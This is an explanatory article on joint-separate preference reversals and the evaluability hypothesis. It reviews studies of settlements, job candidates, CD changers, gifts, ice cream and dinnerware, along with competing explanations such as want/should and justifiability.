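# Joint and separate evaluation: why people rank options differently side by side and alone

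## What is a joint-separate preference reversal?

A joint-separate preference reversal occurs when people rate one of two options higher when they see both together, but rate the other higher when they see each alone. Psychologists described the effect in the early 1990s and have since reported it in judgments of job candidates, second-hand books, politicians, charitable causes and moral dilemmas. Sunstein (2018) discusses examples from consumer behavior, politics and law in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*.

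Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) first demonstrated the reversal in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*. They asked participants to take the side of one homeowner in a dispute with a neighbor over a vacant lot between their houses. Participants judged possible settlements for splitting either the revenue from selling the lot or a tax bill on it. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated each settlement on a scale, one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. These percentages come from a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

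The unequal settlement pays the participant $100 more. People who choose it from the pair act as if the extra $100 outweighs the annoyance of seeing a neighbor do better, while people who rate the equal split higher act as if it does not. Bazerman and colleagues therefore described the result as an instability in how much weight people give to what the other person receives. The leading explanation is that $600 is hard to judge as good or bad without another sum to compare it with, whereas unfairness is immediately obvious.

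### Together, alone and in between

In joint evaluation, people judge two or more options side by side. In separate evaluation, they judge one option without seeing the others. Hsee and colleagues call these evaluation modes. They use J for the option that people favor in joint evaluation and S for the one that people favor in separate evaluation. In the neighbor dispute, J is the $600/$800 settlement and S is the equal split.

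People make everyday decisions in both modes. A car buyer usually compares several models before picking one, while academics tend to take up research projects one at a time, without first comparing alternatives. A house hunter may do both. She first compares the houses already on the market and, if she rejects them all, then decides on each new listing as it appears. Hsee and colleagues point out that she still remembers the earlier houses when she judges a new one, so the two modes are the ends of a continuum, and most decisions fall somewhere between them.

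The same problem arises in the laboratory, where an experimenter can arrange separate evaluation in two ways. One is to show each option to a different group of people, so that nobody who judges one option knows the other exists. The experimenter can also show both options to the same person at different times, but the evaluations are then less separate because the person may remember the first option while judging the second. The 71% figure in the neighbor study is the share of people who rated the equal split above the unequal one, so they must have rated both. The reversal appeared there even though participants had some chance to compare the options from memory.

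Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, also used the middle of the continuum. They gave laypeople pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other did more for the patient's quality of life. Participants put more weight on effectiveness when they saw the two treatments jointly than when they saw them one after the other, so a short gap between the options was apparently enough to change how much effectiveness mattered to them.

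### Mode and scale

Evaluation mode is easy to confuse with evaluation scale, which is the kind of answer the experimenter asks for, such as a choice, a rating or a price. The distinction matters because psychologists had discovered a different preference reversal twenty years earlier, which arises between choosing and pricing.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173, 127 reversed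 their preference every time they had chosen the safer bet, later putting a higher price on the riskier one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed this to the difference between pricing and choosing. A person setting a price starts from the amount to win and usually adjusts it downward by too little, so a large prize inflates the price. Choosing has no such starting point. But the students had also first seen the bets in pairs and then seen them alone. M. K., a participant in a later experiment, gave this as the reason for the change. He said the value of the riskier bet had shifted "because it wasn't being compared with something."

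The neighbor study has the same ambiguity, since participants made a choice in joint evaluation and gave ratings in separate evaluation. To show that the mode alone can reverse a ranking, an experimenter has to keep the question fixed and vary only what people see. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) did this with 112 students, who imagined owning a consulting firm and needing a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the past two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students read about both candidates and some about only one, but all of them said how much salary they would be willing to pay.

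Students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Among students who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades. All the students answered the same question, so the difference in ranking had to come from whether they saw the candidates together or separately.

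The evidence for that result is weaker in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation. Chance alone would produce a lead as large as the $2,000 in joint evaluation about one time in ten, but a gap as large as the one in separate evaluation far less often. In a companion study by Hsee, the separate evaluation result was the weaker one. In that study, 116 students priced two used music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and no defects. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one offered more on average for the undamaged dictionary, but chance would again produce a lead that large about one time in ten. The firm finding in both studies is that the gap between the options changed with the evaluation mode, by an amount that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

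Scale can also reverse a ranking even when the mode stays the same. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw several products at once. People who had to choose favored a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated how likely they were to buy favored a $179 Panasonic. Outside the laboratory, scale and mode usually change together, because choosing between two things involves comparing them, while people who price something tend to think about it alone.

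It is still unclear how much of the classic reversal between choosing and pricing is due to evaluation mode. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) describes two experiments that varied the task and the mode independently. Whether they were choosing or naming a selling price, people favored the riskier gambles when they evaluated gambles separately and the safer ones when they evaluated them in pairs. When the mode was held constant, the classic reversal disappeared. Other evidence suggests that the response scale matters. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were not money but things such as a dinner for two or a week of free movies, as one would expect if asking for a price draws attention to sums of money. Both causes probably contribute to the reversal with bets, so it is a poor test of either one.

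### Groups and individuals

In the hiring study, each student either saw both candidates and gave a salary for each, or saw one candidate and gave one salary. The separate ranking comes only from comparing the average salaries given by the two groups who saw one candidate, so no individual student contradicted themselves.

Such a comparison is still informative because Hsee handed out the versions of the questionnaire at random, so the groups should have been alike apart from what they read. We can therefore conclude that the mode changed how much students in general would pay for one candidate relative to the other, but not that any particular student would have changed his or her ranking. For example, one employer, Ann, might pay candidate J $10,000 more than candidate S in joint evaluation and $1,000 more in separate evaluation. Another, Ben, might pay S $1,000 more in joint evaluation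 and $10,000 more in separate evaluation. On average, J would lead by $4,500 in joint evaluation and S would lead by $4,500 in separate evaluation, even though Ann always prefers J and Ben always prefers S. The change of mode would shift each employer's relative valuation by $9,000 without changing either ranking. Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch (2000), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for "Reversal" Effects in Behavioral Research*, raised the general form of this objection, that unmeasured differences between people could account for reversals.

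One remedy is to have the same people evaluate the options both ways. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) did this in *Moral preference reversals*, using dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In separate evaluation, participants judged it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few. In joint evaluation, they judged the indirect killing worse. The researchers found this reversal first between groups and then again when the same participants made both kinds of judgment, so differences between the groups cannot fully explain it.

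The experiments with bets also recorded both answers from each person, and the results suggest that reversals aren't merely careless mistakes, which should occur in both directions. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases. They chose the riskier bet and then priced the safer one higher in 3.1%. The experiment shows that individuals reverse systematically, but because mode and scale changed together, it doesn't show how many would reverse if only the mode changed.

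A reversal is also a stronger result than a preference that disappears. Some preferences appear when one person judges two options but disappear when different people judge one each. This might happen if people overlook a detail when they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee distinguishes these cases from his own, in which the preference reverses.

### Procedure invariance and the money pump

Economists traditionally assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, and that a question only reveals them. Under this assumption, preferences should satisfy procedure invariance, which Slovic defines as the requirement that they not depend on the method used to elicit them. Similarly, two accurate scales may use different units, but they should agree on which of two stones is heavier. A joint-separate reversal violates procedure invariance, though researchers disagree about whether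 that is a mistake.

Theories of rational choice also require that preferences be coherent, and in particular transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A reversal between choosing and pricing casts doubt on at least one of these requirements. Suppose that a woman would rather play the safer of two bets, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier one at $7. If her prices are accurate, she values the safer bet the same as $4 and the riskier bet the same as $7. Since she prefers the safer bet, it would follow that she prefers $4 to $7, which she presumably does not. Either her preferences are circular or her prices do not match her choices.

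In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman devised a way to tell these causes apart and concluded that mismatched prices are the main one. According to Slovic, only 10% of the reversals they observed involved circular preferences, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Most often, people had priced the riskier bet so high that they would have chosen that sum over the bet itself.

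Incoherent preferences can in principle cost a person money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that leaves the person with the same possessions and less money. For example, a trader could sell the woman with the two bets the riskier one for $7, the price she put on it. He could then swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy that bet back for $4. She would again own no bet and be $3 poorer, and the trader could start over.

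In an experiment with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this money pump. Two refused to change anything, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. A trader can use the pump only on someone who holds both valuations and acts on both. It would not work on the students in the hiring study who each saw one candidate, because the low salary for one candidate and the high salary for the other came from different people.

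Researchers can also present options together or alone to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions this way. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to respond to. The model's context is all the text it can draw on while responding, including the prompt and any earlier conversation. During training, a computer repeatedly calculates a training loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target, and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce it.

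## Why does a comparison change the ranking?

The leading answer is the evaluability hypothesis, which Hsee proposed in the paper that reported the hiring study. An attribute, such as a candidate's grade average, is easy to evaluate if people can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Someone who reads about a single candidate has to rely on the attributes that are easy to evaluate. A second candidate gives them a comparison for the hard ones, which then start to affect their judgment. If one option is better on an easy attribute and the other is better on a hard one, this shift can reverse the ranking.

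An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when its meaning is clear. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveler who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night in a country whose hotel prices he doesn't know. He knows what $50 is and would rather pay less, but he can't tell whether $50 is a bargain. A local could tell, so evaluability depends on who is judging as well as on the attribute. Attributes with only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy for everyone to evaluate without a comparison.

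### What people need to know about an attribute

Suppose two business school applicants are identical except that one scored 610 on the GMAT, an admissions test, and the other scored 590. Anyone who sees both applicants and knows that higher scores are better will rank the first one higher. If different people judge each applicant alone, their ratings depend on what they know about GMAT scores.

Hsee and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, people know only that higher is better. They can't tell how good either score is, so on average they rate both applicants as roughly neutral, and a graph of rating against score is a flat line. In the second, people also know the average score and treat it as the border between good and bad, so the graph is a step. If the average is 500, both applicants look good and get similar ratings, but if it is 600, one looks good and the other bad. In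 the third, people know the best and worst possible scores. They can judge where any score falls between the two, so the graph slopes upward all the way. The slope is steeper when the range is narrow, because a gap of 20 points is a fifth of the range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of the range from 400 to 800.

Real people guess some of what they don't know. They may assume that a score of zero is bad, or that 601 is barely better than an average of 600. Hsee and colleagues therefore expected the flat line to slope slightly and the step to become a smooth S-shaped curve.

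They tested these predictions on 294 students, who imagined working in a university admissions office. The students rated a foreign applicant named Jane on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken a test called the Academic Potential Exam in her own country. Each student saw only one of 12 versions of the questionnaire, which combined four possible scores for Jane with three levels of information about the test. The table shows the average ratings.

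| What students knew about the test | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew only that higher is better rated the top score 0.71 points above the bottom one, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among those who knew the average, ratings jumped by 1.69 points between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of the average, and changed little elsewhere. Students who knew both ends of the range gave each score a different rating, and the gap between top and bottom grew to 5.26 points. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because students who read that Jane scored 1,100 also read that this was the worst possible score. But the gap between the two middle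 scores also grew, from 0.34 points with no information to 2.54 with the full range.

### An easy attribute against a hard one

Each student in the score study saw one applicant, and the applicants differed only in their scores. A reversal needs two options with a trade-off between them, as in the hiring study, where candidate J had more experience with the KY language and candidate S had better grades. The participants attended the university that both candidates had graduated from, so they knew its grading scale, but they were not familiar with KY.

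Hsee checked this by asking the students who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. Their salary offers were higher for the candidate with better grades. Students who saw both candidates could tell that J had written seven times as many programs as S. In joint evaluation, the average offer to J was $6,400 higher, while the offer to S was only $1,500 lower. This is consistent with 70 programs earning J little credit until students saw that S had written only 10.

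The hiring study also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that comparison just makes people pay more attention to numbers, because the ranking reversed even though grades and programs are both numbers. That explanation would fit many other demonstrations of the reversal, in which the easy attribute is a plain fact, such as whether a dictionary has a torn cover, and the hard one is a number, such as how many entries it has. Lemli and Landy note that this pattern is common across the research.

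Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated the hiring study as one of seven experiments with 896 Americans. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data. They raised the salary scale to between $50,000 and $150,000 to allow for inflation, and again found that joint evaluation shifted people toward experience and away from grades. They estimated the shift at more than 0.29 standard deviations, a measure of its size relative to the usual spread of people's answers. They calculated that in the original study, J led by 0.38 standard deviations in joint evaluation and S led by 1.28 in separate evaluation.

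### Switching the reversal off

In the hiring study, the ranking reversed when one attribute was harder to evaluate than the other. But experience and grades differ in other ways too, so this difference may not have caused the reversal. A better test is to make the hard attribute easier to evaluate and change nothing else.

Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for CD changers, which are players that hold several compact discs at once. Changer J held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%. Changer S held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students read that distortion measures sound quality and that lower is better. Some also read that distortion for most changers on the market ranged from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). Within each of these two conditions, some students saw both changers and others saw only one.

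| Information and mode | Changer J (better sound) | Changer S (more discs) |
|---|---|---|
| No range, joint evaluation | $228 | $204 |
| No range, separate evaluation | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, joint evaluation | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, separate evaluation | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, changer J led changer S by $24 in joint evaluation, but S led by $44 in separate evaluation. With the range, J led by $36 in joint evaluation and $45 in separate evaluation. In separate evaluation, the amount people would pay for S fell by $79 once they could see that 0.01% was close to the worst figure on the market, while the amount for J rose by only $10.

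This is the strongest test of the mechanism because the products, attributes and question stayed the same, and only students' ability to tell a good distortion figure from a bad one differed. If comparison favored sound quality for another reason, such as its being the more serious consideration, the reversal should have appeared in both conditions.

When students were given the range, J's lead grew by $12 in joint evaluation, compared with a swing of $89 in separate evaluation. If mentioning the range had made students care more about sound, the lead should have grown a lot in joint evaluation too. The students' own reports also fit the hypothesis. On the same four-point scale as before, their average for how well they understood the distortion figure rose from 1.98 to 2.53 when they had the range, while their average for disc capacity stayed at about 3.2. The weakest result in the study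 is J's $24 lead in joint evaluation without the range, since chance would produce a lead that large about 6 times in 100.

Hsee also produced a reversal by explaining what a rating meant. He showed 98 students televisions with two ratings, called clarity and warranty. One set scored 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. At first, students knew only that higher was better on both ratings, and they offered more for the clearer set whether they saw it alone or with the other. When they learned that the warranty rating was the length of the warranty in months, they still offered more for the clearer set in joint evaluation, but they offered more for the set with the 18-month warranty in separate evaluation. This is weaker evidence than the CD study because the same students answered both questions in a fixed order, and chance would produce the new result in separate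 evaluation about one time in eight.

### Options of different kinds

Some reversals involve options that seem to have no attributes in common. In one study that Hsee and colleagues review, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. People who saw both problems considered the disease more important, but those who saw only one gave more importance to the fishing.

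To explain this, Hsee and colleagues combine evaluability with norm theory, the idea that people judge a thing against what is typical of its category. Most people have little idea how important either problem is in absolute terms. But multiple myeloma seems minor for a human health problem, and cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological one. In separate evaluation, people therefore judge each problem against others in its own category. When they see the two together, they notice that only one concerns human health, which most of them think matters more. This explanation is harder to test than the one for CD changers, because it depends on which category comes to mind, and people could put the same problem in several.

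*General Evaluability Theory* later extended the idea beyond reversals to the question of when people react to differences in something they care about, such as income, gas prices or the temperature of a room.

### A simple model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate when switching between joint and separate evaluation will reverse a ranking.

Suppose that option J is better on a hard attribute and option S is better on an easy one. Call J's advantage on the hard attribute H. It equals the importance of the attribute multiplied by the size of the difference between the options. Call S's advantage on the easy attribute E, calculated the same way. How much of each advantage affects the judgment depends on the evaluation mode, so multiply H by a sensitivity h and E by a sensitivity e. J then ranks higher when

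h × H > e × E, which is the same as E/H < h/e.

S ranks higher when E/H is greater than h/e. For J to win in joint evaluation and S to win in separate evaluation, both of these must hold, each in its own mode:

h/e in separate evaluation < E/H < h/e in joint evaluation.

For example, an employer who fully understood both attributes might pay $150 for each extra program and $3,500 for each extra grade point. Candidate J has written 60 more programs, so H is $9,000. Candidate S has a grade average 1.9 points higher, so E is $6,650, and E/H is about 0.74. If the employer is fully sensitive to both attributes in joint evaluation, h and e are both 1, and J leads by $2,350. If he is still fully sensitive to grades in separate evaluation but only a tenth as sensitive to programs, J's extra programs add only $900, and S leads by $5,750. The ranking reverses because 0.74 lies between 0.1 and 1. The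 numbers in this example were chosen to produce leads close to the real ones of $2,000 and $5,900, so the match is not evidence for the model.

The condition also explains why many changes of mode don't change the ranking. If the employer valued each grade point at $5,000, E would be $9,500 and S would win in both modes. If he valued it at $400, E would be $760 and J would win in both. For the ranking to reverse, the hard attribute must outweigh the easy one when people can evaluate both, and the easy one must still matter enough to decide the ranking when they can't evaluate the hard one.

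The model also helps explain a result in the CD study. Even when given the range, students said they understood distortion less well than disc capacity, yet the reversal disappeared. In the model, the reversal disappears once h/e in separate evaluation rises above E/H, even if the hard attribute is still harder to evaluate than the other one.

If an attribute's influence is its importance multiplied by people's sensitivity to it, an attribute that is hard to evaluate will have less influence, however much people care about it. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines a bias of this form, in which people weight an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate rather than by how relevant they would find it on reflection.

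Only the ratio h/e matters, so the same reversal can happen in two ways. In the example, the employer became less sensitive to programs when he saw one candidate alone. He could instead have stayed fully sensitive to programs and given grades about 2.2 times as much weight as in joint evaluation. S's lead in separate evaluation would have been about the same. The evaluability hypothesis mainly concerns the hard attribute, which gains influence when options are compared. Some rival hypotheses give reasons why the easy attribute might lose influence.

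### Importance and diminishing sensitivity

An older idea is that comparison favors whichever attribute people consider most important. Tversky and colleagues proposed this prominence principle to explain a different reversal. In one study, a candidate for an engineering job scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and another scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the first. Other people saw the same pair with one score missing and filled in a number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers usually implied a preference for the second. Both groups compared two candidates, so this reversal came from the type of question, not the evaluation mode. One could extend the principle to say that the most important attribute also gains weight in joint evaluation. Hsee points out that this would fit the results for the dictionaries and the programmers but not the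 CD changers, because the range did not change which attribute was more important.

Hsee also describes a cause that applies even when people are sure how to judge an attribute. People tend to react less to each additional dollar they gain or lose. Suppose, for example, that their reaction to a sum is its square root. Someone who judges gains of $600 and $500 separately has reactions of 24.5 and 22.4, a difference of 2.1. Someone who sees both may react to the $100 difference itself, which gives a reaction of 10. Comparison therefore gives the attribute more influence.

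Comparing two options makes the difference between them feel larger when both are gains, but smaller when one is a gain and the other a loss. Judged separately, a gain of $100 and a loss of $100 produce reactions of 10 and −10, which are 20 apart. Judged together, the $200 difference produces a reaction of about 14. A ranking could therefore reverse if both options were gains on one attribute, but one was a gain and the other a loss on the second attribute.

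This account can fit the CD study only if we assume that students treated the midpoint of the range, 0.007%, as the border between good and bad sound. Changer J would then be on the good side and changer S on the bad side, which would make the difference between them larger in separate evaluation. But to assume this is to accept the main point of the evaluability hypothesis, that knowing the range changes how people read a figure they see alone.

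### Want and should

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) trace the reversal to a conflict between what people want to do and what they think they should do. In *Negotiating with Yourself and Losing*, they argue that people considering a single option feel less need to justify their decision, so they tend to follow their emotional reaction. When people choose between two options, they feel more need for a reason, which favors the option they think they should pick.

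*Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) defines a "want" option as one that brings more satisfaction immediately than a "should" option, but less in total later on. It adds that comparing the two directly makes this trade-off explicit, which prompts people to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

In the dispute between neighbors, Milkman and colleagues count the settlement that pays the participant more as the "should" option, and the equal split as the "want" option because it avoids the immediate annoyance of getting less than the neighbor. They also apply the distinction to charities, where people gave more to wildlife causes in separate evaluation and more to human health causes in joint evaluation. In a study of hypothetical elections, voters who rated candidates separately preferred one with a clean record who would bring 1,000 jobs to one with a misdemeanor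 conviction who would bring 5,000. When the two ran against each other, voters chose the candidate with the conviction. Milkman and colleagues see the clean candidate as the more immediately appealing one.

Lemli and Landy cite research that gives some independent support to part of this account. In that research, people took longer over joint evaluation and relied less on emotion and more on quantities. The extra time is weak evidence, because reading and comparing two options takes longer than reading one.

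A bigger problem is deciding in advance which option is the "want" and which is the "should." In the neighbor dispute, one could just as well say that people want the extra $100 and should care about fairness. Hsee and colleagues raise the same difficulty for the hiring study, where neither good grades nor experience is obviously the tempting attribute. Milkman and colleagues argue that the account also covers Hsee's dictionaries, because a torn cover causes an immediate negative reaction. That may be true, but the account doesn't explain the CD changers. Learning the range of distortion figures removed that reversal, even though it wouldn't change which CD changer was the "want" option.

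A more recent set of experiments fits both accounts. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely they would be to buy a candy bar from a student raising money for a school sports team. One student had to sell 2 more bars to reach her goal, and the other had to sell 32 more. On a seven-point scale, people who saw both students were more likely to buy from the one further from her goal (5.90 against 4.73). People who saw only one student were more likely to buy if she was close to her goal (5.78 against 5.33).

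The researchers then looked at which of people's other ratings could account for the difference. Ratings of how satisfying it would be to help the student reach her goal did so in separate evaluation, while ratings of how much she needed help did so in joint evaluation. A supporter of the want/should account could describe this as satisfaction giving way to duty. A supporter of the evaluability hypothesis could reply that it is hard to judge how needy a student with 32 bars left is until you see another with 2 left. In a later experiment by Habib and colleagues with three UNICEF projects and real money, people who saw all the projects together found need easier to evaluate than people who saw only one. This supports the evaluability account, though people may also have felt a stronger duty to help.

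### Justifiability

In most of these experiments, the two options differ on two attributes, so a reversal can't show whether the hard attribute gained influence in joint evaluation, the easy one lost it, or both. In *Beyond preference reversal*, Li and Hsee (2019) addressed this by using options that differed on only one attribute and measuring whether that attribute made more difference in joint or in separate evaluation.

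Li and Hsee argue that whether an attribute matters more in joint or separate evaluation depends on its justifiability as well as its evaluability. An attribute is justifiable if people believe they should base their decision on it. Whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs is justifiable to consider but hard to evaluate, so they predict it will matter more in joint evaluation. Whether the programmer belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to see but not a justifiable reason to pay less, so they predict it will matter more in separate evaluation. Their four experiments supported both predictions. One took place in a natural setting, and another varied evaluability and justifiability independently.

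The result for minority candidates is the one that evaluability alone can't explain. People can see which group a candidate belongs to even without a second candidate, so a comparison doesn't make this easier to judge. A likely reason is that someone who offers less to one of two otherwise identical candidates can see that group membership is the only possible reason. Someone who sees only one candidate has no such reminder and may not notice that group membership has affected the offer.

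Justifiability resembles the "should" in the want/should account but is easier to test, because researchers can ask people whether an attribute ought to affect a decision without first working out which option brings more satisfaction now and which brings more later. Justifiability could also explain a reversal that Hsee and colleagues attribute to evaluability combined with norm theory. In a study by Irwin and colleagues, most people chose better air quality in Denver over a video recorder for their own television, but would pay more for the recorder when they considered each alone. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt selfish choosing a recorder over cleaner air for a whole city, whereas putting a price on clean air involves no direct trade-off of that kind.

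Justifiability doesn't explain the CD changer study, where sound quality and capacity are both good reasons to pay more and only the information about distortion varied. It doesn't explain the programmer study either, since employers can reasonably care about both grades and experience. In the neighbor dispute, both causes may contribute, because a payment of $600 is hard to judge alone and envy of a neighbor is an awkward reason to turn down an extra $100. Telling people the usual range of such settlements would help separate the two causes, because it would make $600 easier to judge without making envy easier to justify.

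## How can a worse option win when it is seen alone?

Each of the two programmers had an advantage over the other, as did each of the two CD changers, so a sensible employer or shopper might have preferred either one. In the less-is-better effect, one option is plainly worse than the other, yet people value it more when they see each option alone. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) demonstrated the effect with gifts, ice cream and dinnerware.

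Similar results already existed for gambles. Hsee cites work by Birnbaum and colleagues, who found that people could put a higher value on a gamble with a 5% chance of $96 and a 95% chance of nothing than on one with a 5% chance of $96 and a 95% chance of $24. Theories of how people weigh risky outcomes can explain that result, but they don't apply to a scarf or a cup of ice cream.

### Gifts, ice cream and dinnerware

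In Hsee's first study, 83 students imagined that they were about to study abroad and that a friend had given them a farewell gift. Some read that the gift was a $55 wool coat from a store where wool coats cost $50 to $500. The others read that it was a $45 wool scarf from a store where wool scarves cost $5 to $50. The students rated the friend's generosity from 0 (not generous at all) to 6 (extremely generous), and the average was 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. Students who imagined getting the scarf were also happier with their gift and rated it as more expensive, even though it cost $10 less than the coat.

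Hsee argues that a giver's generosity should depend on what the gift cost, so it doesn't matter that a scarf might be more useful than a coat. Still, a cheap coat isn't worse than an expensive scarf in every way. The study also had no joint evaluation, so it can't show a reversal. Hsee's other three studies addressed both problems.

In the second study, 69 students imagined wanting ice cream on a beach in Chicago. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup. Another served 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. Students saw a drawing of one serving or both, with the measurements, and gave the most they would pay. In the third study, another 98 students saw life-size drawings without measurements. The larger serving now exactly filled its cup, while the smaller one was still overfilled.

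In the last study, 104 students imagined shopping for dinnerware at a clearance sale in a store where sets usually cost between $30 and $60. The smaller set had eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. Of its 40 pieces, 31 were intact, seven more than in the smaller set.

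| What students priced | Better option, seen alone | Worse option, seen alone | Better option, seen together | Worse option, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with measurements (8 oz or 7 oz) | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream in life-size drawings | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware (31 or 24 intact pieces) | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

In all three studies, students offered more for the worse option in separate evaluation and more for the better one in joint evaluation. Each of these six gaps was statistically significant at the 5% level. The offers were hypothetical, unlike the bids in later auctions of baseball cards.

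### Why dominance makes the effect harder to explain away

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The larger dinnerware set dominates the smaller one if we ignore the trouble of throwing away its nine broken pieces. A buyer who threw them away would still have everything in the smaller set, plus six cups and a saucer.

When options involve a trade-off, either ranking may reflect what a person cares about. Someone who pays more for a short dictionary in perfect condition than for a long one with a torn cover may care about covers. Similarly, Hsee points out that a person who turns down a higher salary because colleagues would earn even more may be legitimately worried about their future standing in the company. But how full a cup looks doesn't matter to a buyer beyond the amount of ice cream in it.

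The simple model above can't produce this effect as it stands. If a buyer cares only about the amount of ice cream, the importance of fullness is zero, so S's advantage E is zero and the smaller serving can never win. To explain the effect, we have to assume that fullness influences the price she will pay even though she doesn't care about it, perhaps because she uses it to guess whether 7 or 8 ounces is a lot.

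Dominance also helps answer the objection that reversals could come from differences between people, like those between Ann and Ben. If everyone would pay at least as much for the larger dinnerware set as for the smaller one, and the groups are alike, then the average price people would pay cannot be higher for the smaller set, however much their tastes vary. The $9.44 gap in separate evaluation is therefore hard to explain by differences in taste, even without evidence from joint evaluation.

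Hsee points out that only the experimenter knew one option was better. Students who saw a single set couldn't notice this, so they didn't knowingly violate dominance, and it doesn't follow that any of them preferred less to more.

### Judging a thing against its own kind

Hsee explains these results by combining evaluability with norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. Someone who sees only one gift compares it with others of its kind. A $55 coat is near the bottom of the price range for wool coats, while a $45 scarf is near the top of the range for wool scarves. Each gift's place in its range is easy to evaluate, but it is harder to say whether $45 or $55 is a lot to spend on a farewell gift.

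The reference can also be something other than a product category, such as the cup in the ice cream studies or the total number of pieces in the dinnerware study. In Hsee's account of each case, people care about an amount, such as ounces of ice cream or the number of intact pieces, but can't easily tell whether it is good. They can tell whether it is above or below the reference. The set with 31 intact pieces falls short of its total of 40, while all 24 pieces in the other set are intact. In joint evaluation, each option becomes the reference for the other, and people can see which amount is larger.

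Based on this account, Hsee expects the effect to be weaker among people in the ice cream business, because they know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. He also expects the effect to be unlikely if both servings are overfilled, because both would then look generous.

The price changes between the two modes also fit the account. In both the dinnerware study and the study with life-size drawings, the price changed more for the option that had looked unusually good or bad alone. The larger dinnerware set had looked bad against its reference, and its price was $8.78 higher in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation, while the price of the smaller set was only $2.99 lower. In the drawings, the smaller serving had looked good against its reference, and its price was 42 cents lower in joint evaluation, while the price of the larger serving was 22 cents higher. The groups were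 small, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

### Coral reefs, cancer and the meaning of "important"

In the study of multiple myeloma and cyanide fishing on coral reefs, 100 visitors to a San Francisco museum each rated the importance of one problem, then rated the other with both in mind. Ratings of the problem seen first averaged 3.78 out of 6 for the reefs and 3.24 for the disease. Ratings of the problem seen second averaged 3.62 for the reefs and 4.26 for the disease.

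These ratings are ambiguous because people may judge a thing relative to others of its kind. They may call a bald eagle big and a subcompact car small, even though they know the car is larger. Similarly, a person who rates the damage to coral reefs as important may mean important for an ecological problem. If so, a comparison could change how people use the word "important" without changing how much they care. The scarf study has the same problem, since students may have meant that the friend was generous for someone buying a scarf.

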